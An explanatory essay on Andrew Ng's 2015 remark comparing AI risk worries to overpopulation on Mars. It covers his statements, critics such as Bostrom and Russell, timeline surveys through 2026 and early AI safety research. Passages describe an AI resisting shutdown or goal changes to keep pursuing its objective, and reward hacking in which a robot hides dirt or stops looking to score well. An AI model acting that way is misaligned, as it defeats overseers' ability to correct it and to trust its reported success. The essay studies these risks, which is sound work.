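# Andrew Ng's "overpopulation on Mars" remark about AI risk

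## What Ng said in 2015, and the warnings it answered

In early 2015, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who was then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought the problem might arise one day but was too remote to work on usefully yet. His remark followed a series of public warnings about AI from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and others. It became a standard short statement of the case against worrying about existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

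Ng had direct experience with the technology. He taught at Stanford, founded Google's neural network research project, Google Brain, and led it in 2011 and 2012. In 2012 he also started the online-course company Coursera with Daphne Koller. He joined Baidu in May 2014, according to the career summary in *Andrew Ng, chief scientist, Chinese search giant Baidu* (2016). Baidu, which depends on web search and advertising, hired him to advance deep learning, MIT Technology Review (2014) reported that August. In practice, this meant teaching computers to recognise speech and images. He eventually led an AI group of about 1,300 people, according to the Computer History Museum's *Andrew Ng*. His unexpected departure in March 2017 shook Baidu's share price, according to a news item in Robohub's *Andrew Ng*.

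Deep learning means training many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data. Each artificial "neuron" is a simple mathematical function, and training adjusts the connections between neurons until the network gives good answers. Google Brain drew wide attention to the method in 2012 with a system that learned to recognise cats in YouTube videos (Harris, 2015, *Baidu's chief scientist explains why computers won't take over the world*). Most of the commercial value came from supervised learning, in which the system trains on examples that pair an input with the correct output. For Baidu's speech system, Ng's team trained the network on recordings paired with their transcripts, without first teaching it the separate sounds that linguists use to describe a language. Ng thought this was still far from human-level AI, which could do roughly any intellectual task a person can, and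 that was largely why he was calm about the dangers.

### The warnings

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* came out in the summer of 2014. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought. In outline, he argued that once somebody builds a machine as capable as a person, its makers or the machine itself may improve it quickly, so it could soon be far beyond human level. In his view, a system's intelligence places almost no limit on what goals it can have, so a superintelligence could pursue something as trivial as making paperclips. Yet almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources, keep itself running and stop people from changing its aims. A superintelligence with goals even somewhat different from ours would therefore have both a reason to push humanity aside and the ability to do it, and the first one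 might build up a lead that nobody could reverse. Bostrom compared our position to that of gorillas, whose survival now depends more on human choices than on their own.

The argument requires neither malice nor sentience, the capacity to have experiences and feelings. In a passage that Quotewise reprints, Bostrom imagined humanity dying of "habitat destruction" as an AI covered the Earth's surface with solar panels and nuclear reactors for its own purposes. Ng's replies the following year were nearly all about machines that become sentient or turn evil, so they fit the newspaper version of the worry better than the book's.

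Much of the newspaper version came from Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. In August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". That October, he said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that with AI "we are summoning the demon". *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018), a book of interviews with AI researchers, recounts both remarks as landmarks of the public alarm. In a BBC interview that December, Hawking said, "Full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race," as quoted by Scientific American. Early in 2015, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said in a question-and-answer session on Reddit, "I don't understand why some people are not concerned," as quoted in *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away* (Markoff, 2015).

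In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter on AI. The letter was much milder than the headlines around it. The signatories recommended more research into making AI systems "robust and beneficial", but did not ask anyone to stop or slow down. They attached a list of research questions that ranged from the labour market and the law on driverless cars to the control of superintelligence. Many of them built AI for a living. Wikipedia's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* names Thomas Dietterich, then president of the field's main scientific association, Eric Horvitz, Francesca Rossi, Yann LeCun and the founders of Google DeepMind. It does not name Ng, but it lists only a few of the several thousand people who eventually signed, so this does not prove that he didn't sign.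 The letter does show that the disagreement in early 2015 was not simply between practitioners and worried outsiders, though the press often presented it that way.

### From "distraction" to Mars

Ng's first replies did not mention Mars. In *AI Won't End the World, But It Might Take Your Job*, McMillan (2015) reported on 2 February that Ng had called talk of an apocalyptic superintelligence a "distraction" from more serious issues, chiefly jobs, at a deep learning conference in San Francisco at the end of January. McMillan also interviewed people who had attended a closed meeting on AI in Puerto Rico that winter. They thought that both near-term and long-term problems deserved attention, but that the long-term ones were getting all the press.

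An interview with Ng by Garling (2015), *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks*, appeared the same day. The two men had run out of time at the conference, so Garling asked by email whether AI was a potential threat. Ng replied that fears of "evil killer robots" were "overblown". "There's a big difference between intelligence and sentience," he wrote, adding that software could be getting more intelligent without being about to become sentient. His reply contains most of his later argument, but not the comparison to overpopulation on Mars.

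The comparison was in print by 27 February, when Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015) linked to an interview with Ng on the news site Fusion. The interviewer mentioned having spoken to him "yesterday". The interview survives on other sites, including Jezebel, as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, and it remains the fullest version of the remark. When the interviewer brought up Musk and Hawking, Ng replied that he saw no realistic path from the software he and his colleagues were shipping to software that would "turn evil". Asked to project the growth of computing power forward and say whether he foresaw sentient AI in 40 years, he talked about the shortcomings of present algorithms, and the interviewer told readers that this was not an answer.

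Ng said that he did not work on "preventing AI from turning evil" for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". In a few hundred years, he said, people might have colonised Mars, and overcrowding there might be a serious problem, with heavy pollution and people dying of it. Somebody might ask how he could not care about those deaths. "Well, it's just not productive to work on that right now," he said. He said that some AI might turn evil "maybe hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands of years from now", but with the prospect so distant, "I don't know how to productively work on that."

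The longer version of the remark is more careful than its reputation suggests. Ng allowed that some AI might turn evil one day. He claimed that the danger was centuries away and that nobody could do useful work on it in the meantime, and a person could accept the first claim but reject the second. He also discussed his own choice of work but not other people's. For balance, the interviewer mentioned DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, who had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google.

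### The Nvidia conference and Boao

Three weeks later, Musk and Ng spoke on the same stage, two days apart. The event was the GPU Technology Conference, held in San Jose from 16 to 20 March by Nvidia, which makes the graphics processors that researchers use to train neural networks. On Tuesday the 17th, Nvidia's chief executive, Jen-Hsun Huang, interviewed Musk and immediately raised his "demon" remark. Musk answered that "strong" AI worried him more than specialised systems such as self-driving cars, according to Smith's *NVIDIA GTC 2015 Keynote Live Blog* (2015). BabelTechReviews' *Nvidia's GTC 2015 Wrap-Up* (2015), an attendee's account, describes a defensive Musk who insisted that he had said "potentially" and called self-driving only "a narrow form" of AI. Neither he nor Ng feared the products on show in San Jose, but they disagreed about what would come after them and how soon.

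Ng gave his keynote, "Deep Learning: What's Next", on Thursday the 19th (JetsonHacks, *GTC 2015 Keynotes*). The abstract, which insideHPC reprinted, said that hype had linked deep learning to "everything from world peace to evil killer robots" and that the talk would sort the hype from the reality. Nvidia's blog published a report that afternoon, and a copy survives in a collection of the company's posts, NVIDIA's *How GPU Technology Helps (Prime) Time Fly* (2015). In that report, Ng granted that technology might in hundreds of years reach "a point where there could be a chance of evil killer robots". But he said he did not work on "preventing artificial intelligence from going evil" for the same reason that he did not work on "solving the problem of overpopulation on the planet Mars".

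People who quote the remark today often use a different text. In a critical blog post, *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated*, Montgomery (2023) quotes Ng as saying "There's a big difference between intelligence and sentience" and then "There could be a race of killer robots in the far future" before he mentions Mars. The opening sentence matches Ng's February email to Garling word for word. Ng may have reused the line, or somebody may have later combined two statements. Nvidia's report is safer to quote because it dates from the day of the speech, but the substance hardly differs. In both versions, Ng puts the danger in the far future and concedes that it could arrive.

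On 29 March, ten days after the keynote, Robin Li, chief executive of Ng's employer Baidu, questioned Musk and Gates at a breakfast discussion he hosted at the Boao Forum for Asia, an annual conference on the Chinese island of Hainan. Musk compared AI to nuclear research. "Releasing the energy is easy; containing that energy safely is very difficult," he said, according to the transcription in CSER's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015), a note from a Cambridge research centre on existential risk. He wanted "vastly more effort" to go into AI safety than into advancing AI. Liu's China Daily report, *Tech tycoons' take on innovation in BFA* (2015), adds that he did not oppose developing AI but thought that "we cannot rush".

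Gates said that his view of the risk was no different, and recommended Bostrom's book. 33rd Square's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk Discuss Superintelligence and More* (2015) also quotes at length an argument of his own. He said that evolution has given people a general-purpose learning algorithm that runs on very poor hardware. The brain is slow, has little memory, can send data to another brain only by talking, and has to start from nothing with every child. Nobody had yet written that algorithm in software, he said, but when somebody did, the machine would pass the human level "almost as soon as that algorithm is implanted in silicon", and it could then read everything people had put on the internet.

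Gates, like Ng, believed that a central piece of human-level AI was missing. Ng had told Fusion that it would need algorithms "significantly different" from the existing ones, and he took this gap as a reason to leave the problem alone. Gates thought the gap meant there might be very little warning, because someone could find the missing idea at any time and the hardware to exploit it would already exist.

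Tegmark (2015) reported in *Gates & Musk discuss AI* that Gates asked, of people who dismissed the subject, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" Ng, Li's own chief scientist, was one of those people. None of these accounts mentions Li raising Ng's comparison with his guests, but they are short summaries of a longer conversation, so he may have done so.

### Later versions, 2015 to 2017

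Ng kept using the comparison for two years, and it changed over that time. Garling interviewed him again in the spring of 2015, over Skype, and asked for the most valid reason to worry about destructive AI. In the text reposted on 6 May as Ciencia en Canoa's *Andrew Ng* (2015), Ng allowed that in hundreds of years, if people invented a technology nobody had yet heard of, "maybe a computer could turn evil". He said he did not know what would happen even five years ahead. In February he had said that he did not *work on* the problem, but now he said that he did not *worry* about it, because people had never set foot on Mars and so could not "productively worry" about overpopulation there.

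In September, Ng told Harris that "evil killer robots and super-intelligence hype" was overblown. He said the fears might be just passing their peak, but added that he could be wrong. He did not mention Mars in that conversation.

Ng made the remark most bluntly in an answer on the question-and-answer site Quora, which HuffPost republished as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*. The republished text has no date, but it introduces Ng as Baidu's chief scientist, which places the answer before he left the company in 2017. Worrying about "AI evil superintelligence today", he wrote, "is like worrying about overpopulation on the planet Mars", and he added, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" This version uses Bostrom's word, superintelligence, and adds "evil" to it. It omits the hundreds or thousands of years and any statement that the danger might one day be real. Ng saw no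 "realistic path to AI threatening humanity" and went beyond describing his own priorities to criticize other people's, complaining that the fear was already leading policymakers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom".

In speech he was milder. "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars," he told the Structure Data conference in San Francisco on 9 March 2016. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that Ng also admitted that robots might some day be intelligent enough to be a worry. He did not "object to people starting committees to study this", he said, "but I don't want to be on it." That is hard to reconcile with the Quora answer, because a committee may be a reasonable way to monitor a remote danger but wastes money if the danger is a phantom.

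A year later, speaking at Stanford's business school, Ng softened the comparison again. According to Lynch (2017), he said that worrying about "evil AI killer robots" was "a little bit like" worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Lynch's account appeared on 11 March, less than two weeks before news broke that Ng was leaving Baidu. Ng saw "no clear path to how AI can become sentient", and said that if it did, it might take hundreds or thousands of years. He had restored his earlier concession but applied it to sentience, which Bostrom's argument had never required.

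In November 2017, Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne quoted Ng's remark in *AI's Promise and Risks* with an ending that the earlier versions lack: "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out". They contrasted it with an open letter in which 116 technology figures had urged the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners call these weapons killer robots too, but Ng had been talking about software that turns on humanity of its own accord. A weapon that kills on an army's orders needs neither sentience nor superintelligence, and the letter's signatories were not looking centuries ahead.

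## The claim that dangerous AI was centuries away

Ng's comparison to Mars depended on four claims about the technology. He usually made them together, but they are separate, and some have held up much better than others:

- The software that companies were shipping in 2015 had no realistic path to "turning evil".
- Intelligence is not sentience, so software could get cleverer without getting any closer to having feelings.
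- Human-level AI would need algorithms significantly different from the existing ones.
- If AI ever became dangerous, that would happen hundreds or thousands of years from now.

### The evidence from speech and translation

Most of the technical evidence Ng gave was about how machines learned. Speaking to Harris, he described supervised learning as a mapping from an input X to an output Y. In speech recognition, X is an audio clip and Y is its transcript. During training, the network produces a transcript of a clip, and the training program measures how far it is from the correct one and slightly adjusts the network's connections to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the network can transcribe clips that were not in its training data. With different pairs, the same method can produce a spam filter (X is an email, Y is "spam" or "not spam") or a system that predicts which advertisement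 a user will click.

The finished speech network only turns clips into text. It makes no plans and has no aim that anyone could obstruct, which is a good reason to doubt that it will turn on its makers. Ng called supervised learning "such a narrow form of learning". People also learn by observing the world without labels, and he thought that algorithms for this, known as unsupervised learning, were still rudimentary. In his Quora answer, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, Ng pointed out that supervised learning is also limited in practice because it can use only as much data as somebody has labelled.

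His other evidence came from machine translation. He told Splinter's interviewer that English-to-Chinese systems had "read" nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, yet translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Ng concluded that "the human's learning algorithm is very different".

This was a reasonable reading of the systems of 2015, and many specialists agreed that something was missing. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013 and asked which research approaches would contribute most to machines that could do most human jobs. Respondents could choose several. About 40% chose artificial neural networks, fewer than chose cognitive science, and a third chose methods "currently completely unknown". Ng had more faith in neural networks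 than most of them. In 2010 he had proposed to Google's leaders that training neural networks on vast amounts of data could lead to human-level AI, and he later told TIME that he was "quite bullish about AGI, even back then". That is hard to reconcile with the claim that dangerous AI was centuries away, unless he thought human-level AI would be harmless.

The last step of the translation argument is weak. People may well learn differently from machines, but a machine that learns less efficiently can still match them if it has more data and computing power, as happened with translation. In his *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) for a US Senate forum, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, listed translation among the tasks on which deep learning had reached roughly human level. He also noted that language models had absorbed thousands of times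 more text than any person. The inefficiency Ng had noticed eight years earlier remained, but machines could translate well despite it.

### Whether it took new algorithms

Several new methods came into use after 2015. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, a network design in which each word of a passage can draw directly on all the others. It also trains efficiently on large numbers of processors. Developers then trained transformers by self-supervised pretraining, in which the network predicts the next word of a text and its prediction is compared with the actual word. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the answers. Later they added large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*,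 names pretraining and reinforcement learning as two of the four drivers of recent progress. The others are extra computation while a model works on its answer, and software that lets it act as an agent.

On one view, this proves Ng right. A bigger version of Baidu's speech recogniser would only have been better at recognising speech. Ng had written on Quora that everyone in his group hoped for a breakthrough beyond supervised learning, but that none of them could predict when it would come. Self-supervised pretraining, which removed the need for labels, looks a lot like that breakthrough.

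On the other view, very little changed except the scale. Predicting the next word still maps X to Y, where X is the text so far and Y is the next word. Training still consists of small adjustments to a many-layered network, and reinforcement learning is decades older than the deep learning boom. Ng had told Harris that progress came mostly from more computing power and data, which he compared to a rocket's engine and fuel. Russell cites an estimate that computing budgets for the largest projects grew 100-million-fold between 2012 and 2023.

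The new ideas mattered, but they added to deep learning rather than replacing it, and the most important arrived within about five years. Ng was therefore partly right that the field needed new ideas, but wrong to treat this as a sign that the danger was remote. Gates had argued at Boao that a missing idea could turn up with little warning. It is not settled whether the present methods are enough. Russell thought in 2023 that language models were "probably a piece of the AGI puzzle", with other pieces still unknown. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay by a Google DeepMind researcher, treats larger models and new technological paradigms as separate routes from human-level AI to superintelligence.

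### Sentience and competence

Ng was right that intelligence and sentience are different, but neither Bostrom's argument nor Russell's depends on sentience. In a footnote to his Senate statement, Russell blamed films such as *Terminator* and *Ex Machina* for the idea that machines become dangerous by becoming conscious. "In fact, competence is the problem," he wrote, just as it is for someone playing chess against a stronger program, which wins without having any feelings about its opponent.

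In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (October 2019), Russell explains how a competent machine could do harm. Under what he calls the "standard model" of AI, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds a way to achieve it. But people cannot write down everything they care about, and a capable machine may sacrifice whatever the objective leaves out if that helps achieve it. Russell thought this was already happening on a small scale. Social media companies had set their algorithms to maximise clicks, and the algorithms had learned to do so by manipulating what users wanted.

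Russell also thought that people could not simply switch off a superintelligent machine. Like Bostrom, he thought that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep itself running, because it cannot achieve the goal while it is off. Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, had argued that AIs would have no instinct for self-preservation unless engineers built one in. Russell answered that a machine would not need the instinct, because its goal would be reason enough to stay on.

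Russell's argument shows that a machine need not be sentient to be dangerous, but it doesn't refute Ng's claim about the software of 2015. A speech recogniser does not act in the world over days or weeks, and it has nothing to gain from disabling an off switch. Russell's argument applies only to a machine that pursues an objective through many steps and is capable enough to defeat people who object.

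Language models fit the argument less well than Russell's earlier examples. He acknowledged in 2023 that developers train them to imitate people rather than to achieve a specified objective. He thought this made matters worse, since nobody can tell which human goals the models have picked up, and many laboratories were already using them as parts of agents. A sceptic could reply that a system made by imitating people might pursue its goals less single-mindedly than the machines in the standard model. That is a serious reply, but it concerns the systems' goals and doesn't depend on whether they are sentient.

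Even on its own, Ng's confidence about sentience now looks less secure. He told Fusion that most people he talked to did not think the field was on the path to it. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2034, and 70% by 2100.

### What specialists expected

If the danger comes from competence, it matters when machines will be competent enough. Ng never quite gave a date for that. When he spoke of hundreds or thousands of years, he was referring to AI turning evil, and he did not answer Fusion's question about the next 40 years. But in the same interview he said computers might be creative some day and that "this might be hundreds of years from now", so he seems to have had long timescales in mind for ability as well as for malice.

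Most specialists expected human-level AI much sooner. Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to 549 people and received 170 replies. The median respondent thought there was a 50% chance that, by 2040, a machine could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Many respondents had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom helped organise, which may have biased the result. But the median date was still 2050 among the 29 respondents drawn from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors.

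Grace, Salvatier and colleagues had a better sample in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In 2016 they wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 people (21%) replied. They also asked about a harder milestone, when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine. They asked some respondents instead when every occupation would be fully automatable, which is nearly the same question, and the forecast gave that a 50% chance within 122 years.

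That last figure, 122 years, is the best support for Ng in the surveys. It also shows how uncertain the estimates are, since a change of wording moved the answer by more than 70 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also warns that people optimistic about AI's potential may be more likely to end up in the samples. Still, 122 years is far short of "thousands", and the same respondents saw a 10% chance of full automation within 20 years.

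The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the most recent survey with comparable dates, from a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that human-level AI existed. If that happened, the median expected date was 2050. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. AIMultiple gives the sample as 205 experts and 52 superforecasters.

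| Survey | Asked in | Respondents | Milestone | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| Follow-up, in *Futures with Digital Minds* | 2023 | 1,714 | Same as in 2016 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | 205 experts | Nearly all non-physical work, better than 90% of professionals | 2050, if before 2100 |

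The milestones differ, so the dates do not form a single trend.

### Where things stood in late 2026

Experts' short-range forecasts are easier to check, and recent ones have mostly underestimated progress. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, published by 80,000 Hours, reports that AI researchers in 2022 did not expect AI to write simple Python code until about 2027, but that it could do so by 2024 at the latest. In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies had overestimated it only slightly.

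The 2026 panel had a similar experience. METR, a group that tests AI models, estimates the longest software task a model can complete with an 80% success rate, measuring length by the time the task takes a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was an hour and a half, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

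In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which said that these companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". It asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow AI development if necessary.

Forecasters still disagreed about how soon that would happen. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted on 10 November that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI would probably replace human AI researchers in 2027. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. The prediction therefore relied heavily on one uncertain number, since METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive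 before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had been much more cautious that spring. Its experts' median forecast gave only a 25% chance that human-level AI would arrive by 2039, even assuming that it would arrive before 2100.

In an interview with Fast Company that February, Ng still said that human-level AI was decades away, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*. His definition was demanding: AI that can perform any intellectual task a person can, including learning to drive. His estimate is much later than that of Lifland and colleagues, but it is compatible with the expert panel's median of 2050 and well within the range of informed opinion. It is also far shorter than the hundreds or thousands of years he mentioned in 2015, although he was then talking about AI turning evil, not AI matching people.

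## Whether the Mars comparison holds, and whether work could start early

Ng could have been wrong about when human-level AI would arrive and still right not to work on its risks yet. He argued that even a real future problem is not worth working on while nobody knows how to do so productively. Someone in 1900 who correctly foresaw computer viruses, for example, could have done nothing useful about them. Conversely, a danger two centuries away may deserve work today if the first steps are clear and will take a long time.

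### Russell's two replies

Russell answered Ng by name in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and in a magazine article based on it. His first reply was that the right time to start on a serious problem depends on how long people need to prepare a solution as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, he argued, the world would launch an emergency project at once rather than wait until 2068, because nobody could say in advance how long the work would take.

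Russell's second reply was that the comparison is false. Overpopulation on Mars sounds silly partly because nobody is trying to move billions of people there. But people were already devoting huge resources to making AI more capable, "with very little thought devoted to what happens if we succeed". He instead compared AI development to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat on arrival.

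Ng told Google's leaders in 2010 that large neural networks could lead to human-level AI, so he had at least considered that goal, though he could answer that Baidu's speech recogniser was not an attempt to reach it. Russell did not mention another flaw in the comparison. Overcrowding builds up slowly, and settlers could correct their mistakes as they went. With a superintelligence, humanity "likely gets only one chance to get the response right", according to Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*.

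Russell's asteroid comparison is loaded too. Astronomers would know the asteroid's path and when it would hit, and would understand the physics of deflecting it. In 2015 nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive or what kind of program it would be.

Russell's point about timing still holds when the date is uncertain, as an invented example shows. Suppose that making AI safe takes 20 years of work, and that dangerous AI has a 10% chance of arriving in year 15 and a 30% chance each of arriving in year 30, year 60 and year 200. People who start now finish in year 20, so they have a 10% chance of being too late. If they wait 15 years, they finish in year 35, and that chance rises to 40%, even though the danger is probably at least 60 years away. If work starts in year *s* and takes *L* years, the chance of being too late is the chance that the danger arrives before year *s* + *L*.

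This assumes that a year of work now achieves as much as a year of work later, which is the very thing Ng doubted.

### The case for waiting

The best defence of Ng came from Toby Ord, a philosopher who took the danger seriously and worked with Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Ord wrote in July 2014 that people are "nearsighted" about the future. A researcher might spend a decade trying to make self-improving AI safe, then discover that another part of AI mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done right away had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

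That discount makes a large difference to the invented example. The table assumes people start now, but their first 15 years of work are worth less than later years.

| Value of the first 15 years of work | Year the work is finished | Chance of being too late |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 20 | 10% |
| Half | 27.5 | 10% |
| A tenth | 33.5 | 40% |
| None (the same as waiting) | 35 | 40% |

In this example, early work is still well worth doing at half value, but at Ord's discount an early start gains only a year and a half and does not change the outcome. The disagreement between Ng and Russell therefore depends largely on how useful early work would be.

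Ord still saw value in early work on the problem. He thought that training researchers, raising money and working out which questions matter would keep their value however AI developed, and that an early hour spent recruiting people might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to be done in sequence, like building the storeys of a skyscraper. He credited Owen Cotton-Barratt with the argument that if the danger comes sooner than expected, few people will have worked on it by then, so each early contribution will matter more. Ord's essay therefore supports Ng's decision not to do technical research on the problem better than it supports Ng's later view that worrying about it was pointless.

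Expert attention was also scarce. According to Lynch, Ng told his Stanford audience in 2017 that talent was the scarcest resource in AI. Any deep learning specialist who worked on a distant danger had to give up other work, which was plentiful in 2015.

Even readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people already worried about AI, disagreed over the remark in March 2015. In the thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" stands for unfriendly AI), one commenter wrote that Ng's "I don't know how to productively work on that" seemed accurate "even after looking into the issue". Another said that people were confusing several disputes: whether intelligence limits an AI's goals, whether the danger was near, and whether it would look like a Hollywood film. The commenter added that none of these addressed Ng's objection that he saw no fruitful open problem.

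Others thought the analogy was loaded. One argued that working on overpopulation on Mars would be absurd, so the comparison made work on AI risk seem ridiculous too. The same commenter feared that it would push the subject back towards being a "weird problem only weird people will spend time worrying about". Both complaints have merit, since Ng's example implied more than his modest literal claim.

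Ng's view has some historical support. In AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), Rick Korzekwa looked for cases in which people had tackled a severe, complex problem decades ahead, without wide scientific concern, experience of similar problems or feedback on their progress. He spent only about half an hour on each of roughly 20 leads and found no clear example, though he thought six deserved a closer look, including the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The main difference between the cases and AI risk was that people had more feedback. Those preparing for Hurricane Katrina could learn from earlier hurricanes, and Swiss military planners could watch other countries' wars. If feedback matters that much, early work on AI would have the best chance of succeeding where researchers could test their ideas on existing systems.

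### What the early work produced

Sixteen months after Ng's remark, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five research problems that people could start testing right away. Dario Amodei had worked with Ng at Baidu, and by then both he and Olah were at Google Brain, which Ng had founded. They agreed with Ng about some things. They thought that discussing superintelligence could lead to needless speculation, and that systems which only make recommendations to users, "such as speech systems", had relatively little potential to cause harm. But they expected more AI systems to act directly on the world, and they used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to show what could go wrong:

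- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. Its designers can penalise breaking vases, but they cannot list everything else it might break.
- **Reward hacking.** The robot earns a reward when it sees no mess, so it closes its eyes.
- **Scalable oversight.** Nobody has time to inspect every room closely, so the designers train the robot on cheaper signals, such as whether any dirt is visible. The robot can satisfy those by hiding the dirt.
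- **Safe exploration.** The robot learns by trial and error, but it must never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift.** The robot learned to clean offices, and its methods are dangerous in a factory.

Amodei and colleagues mostly offered questions and suggested experiments. The next year, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced simple test environments for several of these problems. Two standard learning algorithms became good at earning the reward they received, but failed the tests in which that reward differed from what the designers wanted. The researchers had expected this, since neither algorithm could detect the difference.

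Russell was working on a more theoretical approach that drew on some of Ng's earlier research. In 2000, Ng and Russell published a paper on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and infers what that person is trying to achieve. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, turned this into a game between a human and a robot. Both players score according to what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is. The robot therefore has a reason to learn this from the human, who has a reason to teach it.

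In one of their examples, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips. A robot that took that choice at face value would probably overestimate her preference for paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. She does better to make one of each, which signals that she likes them about equally. The robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

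A robot that is unsure what people want may also let them switch it off, because someone lunging for the switch is evidence that the robot is doing something they do not want. The Slate Star Codex review of Russell's *Human Compatible* explains this but also describes a serious gap in the theory. Suppose a robot has good evidence that someone values paperclips at 80 cents, but the real figure is 80 cents at weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. The robot could not discover this if it never considered the possibility, but if it considered every possibility, it could never learn anything general. Russell acknowledged that nobody had a working system that solved this. Two years after the original paper, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) made it possible to solve larger games, but described the work as "still far" from handling the real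 world.

The third piece of early work had much more practical influence. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a game-playing program. People chose the clip that was closer to what they wanted. The researchers used supervised learning to train a second network, a "reward model", to predict these choices, and then trained the first system to earn a high score from it. If the model gives the two clips total scores of R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

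exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Christiano and colleagues described their method as a special case of the cooperative game, one in which the human can communicate only by stating preferences.

The method let people train a system to do something they could recognise but could not easily define. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), Amodei, Christiano and Ray reported that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgments, which took less than an hour to collect. A scoring formula they had spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant flip.

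OpenAI later applied the same idea to language. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), people compared GPT-3's answers to the same prompts, and researchers used their choices to train InstructGPT, which followed instructions more reliably. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have used versions of the method. Researchers were still revising it in 2026. *PAWS* (2026) keeps the short segments because people find it hard to compare long stretches of behaviour reliably. *SP3O* (2026) does not use a separate reward model.

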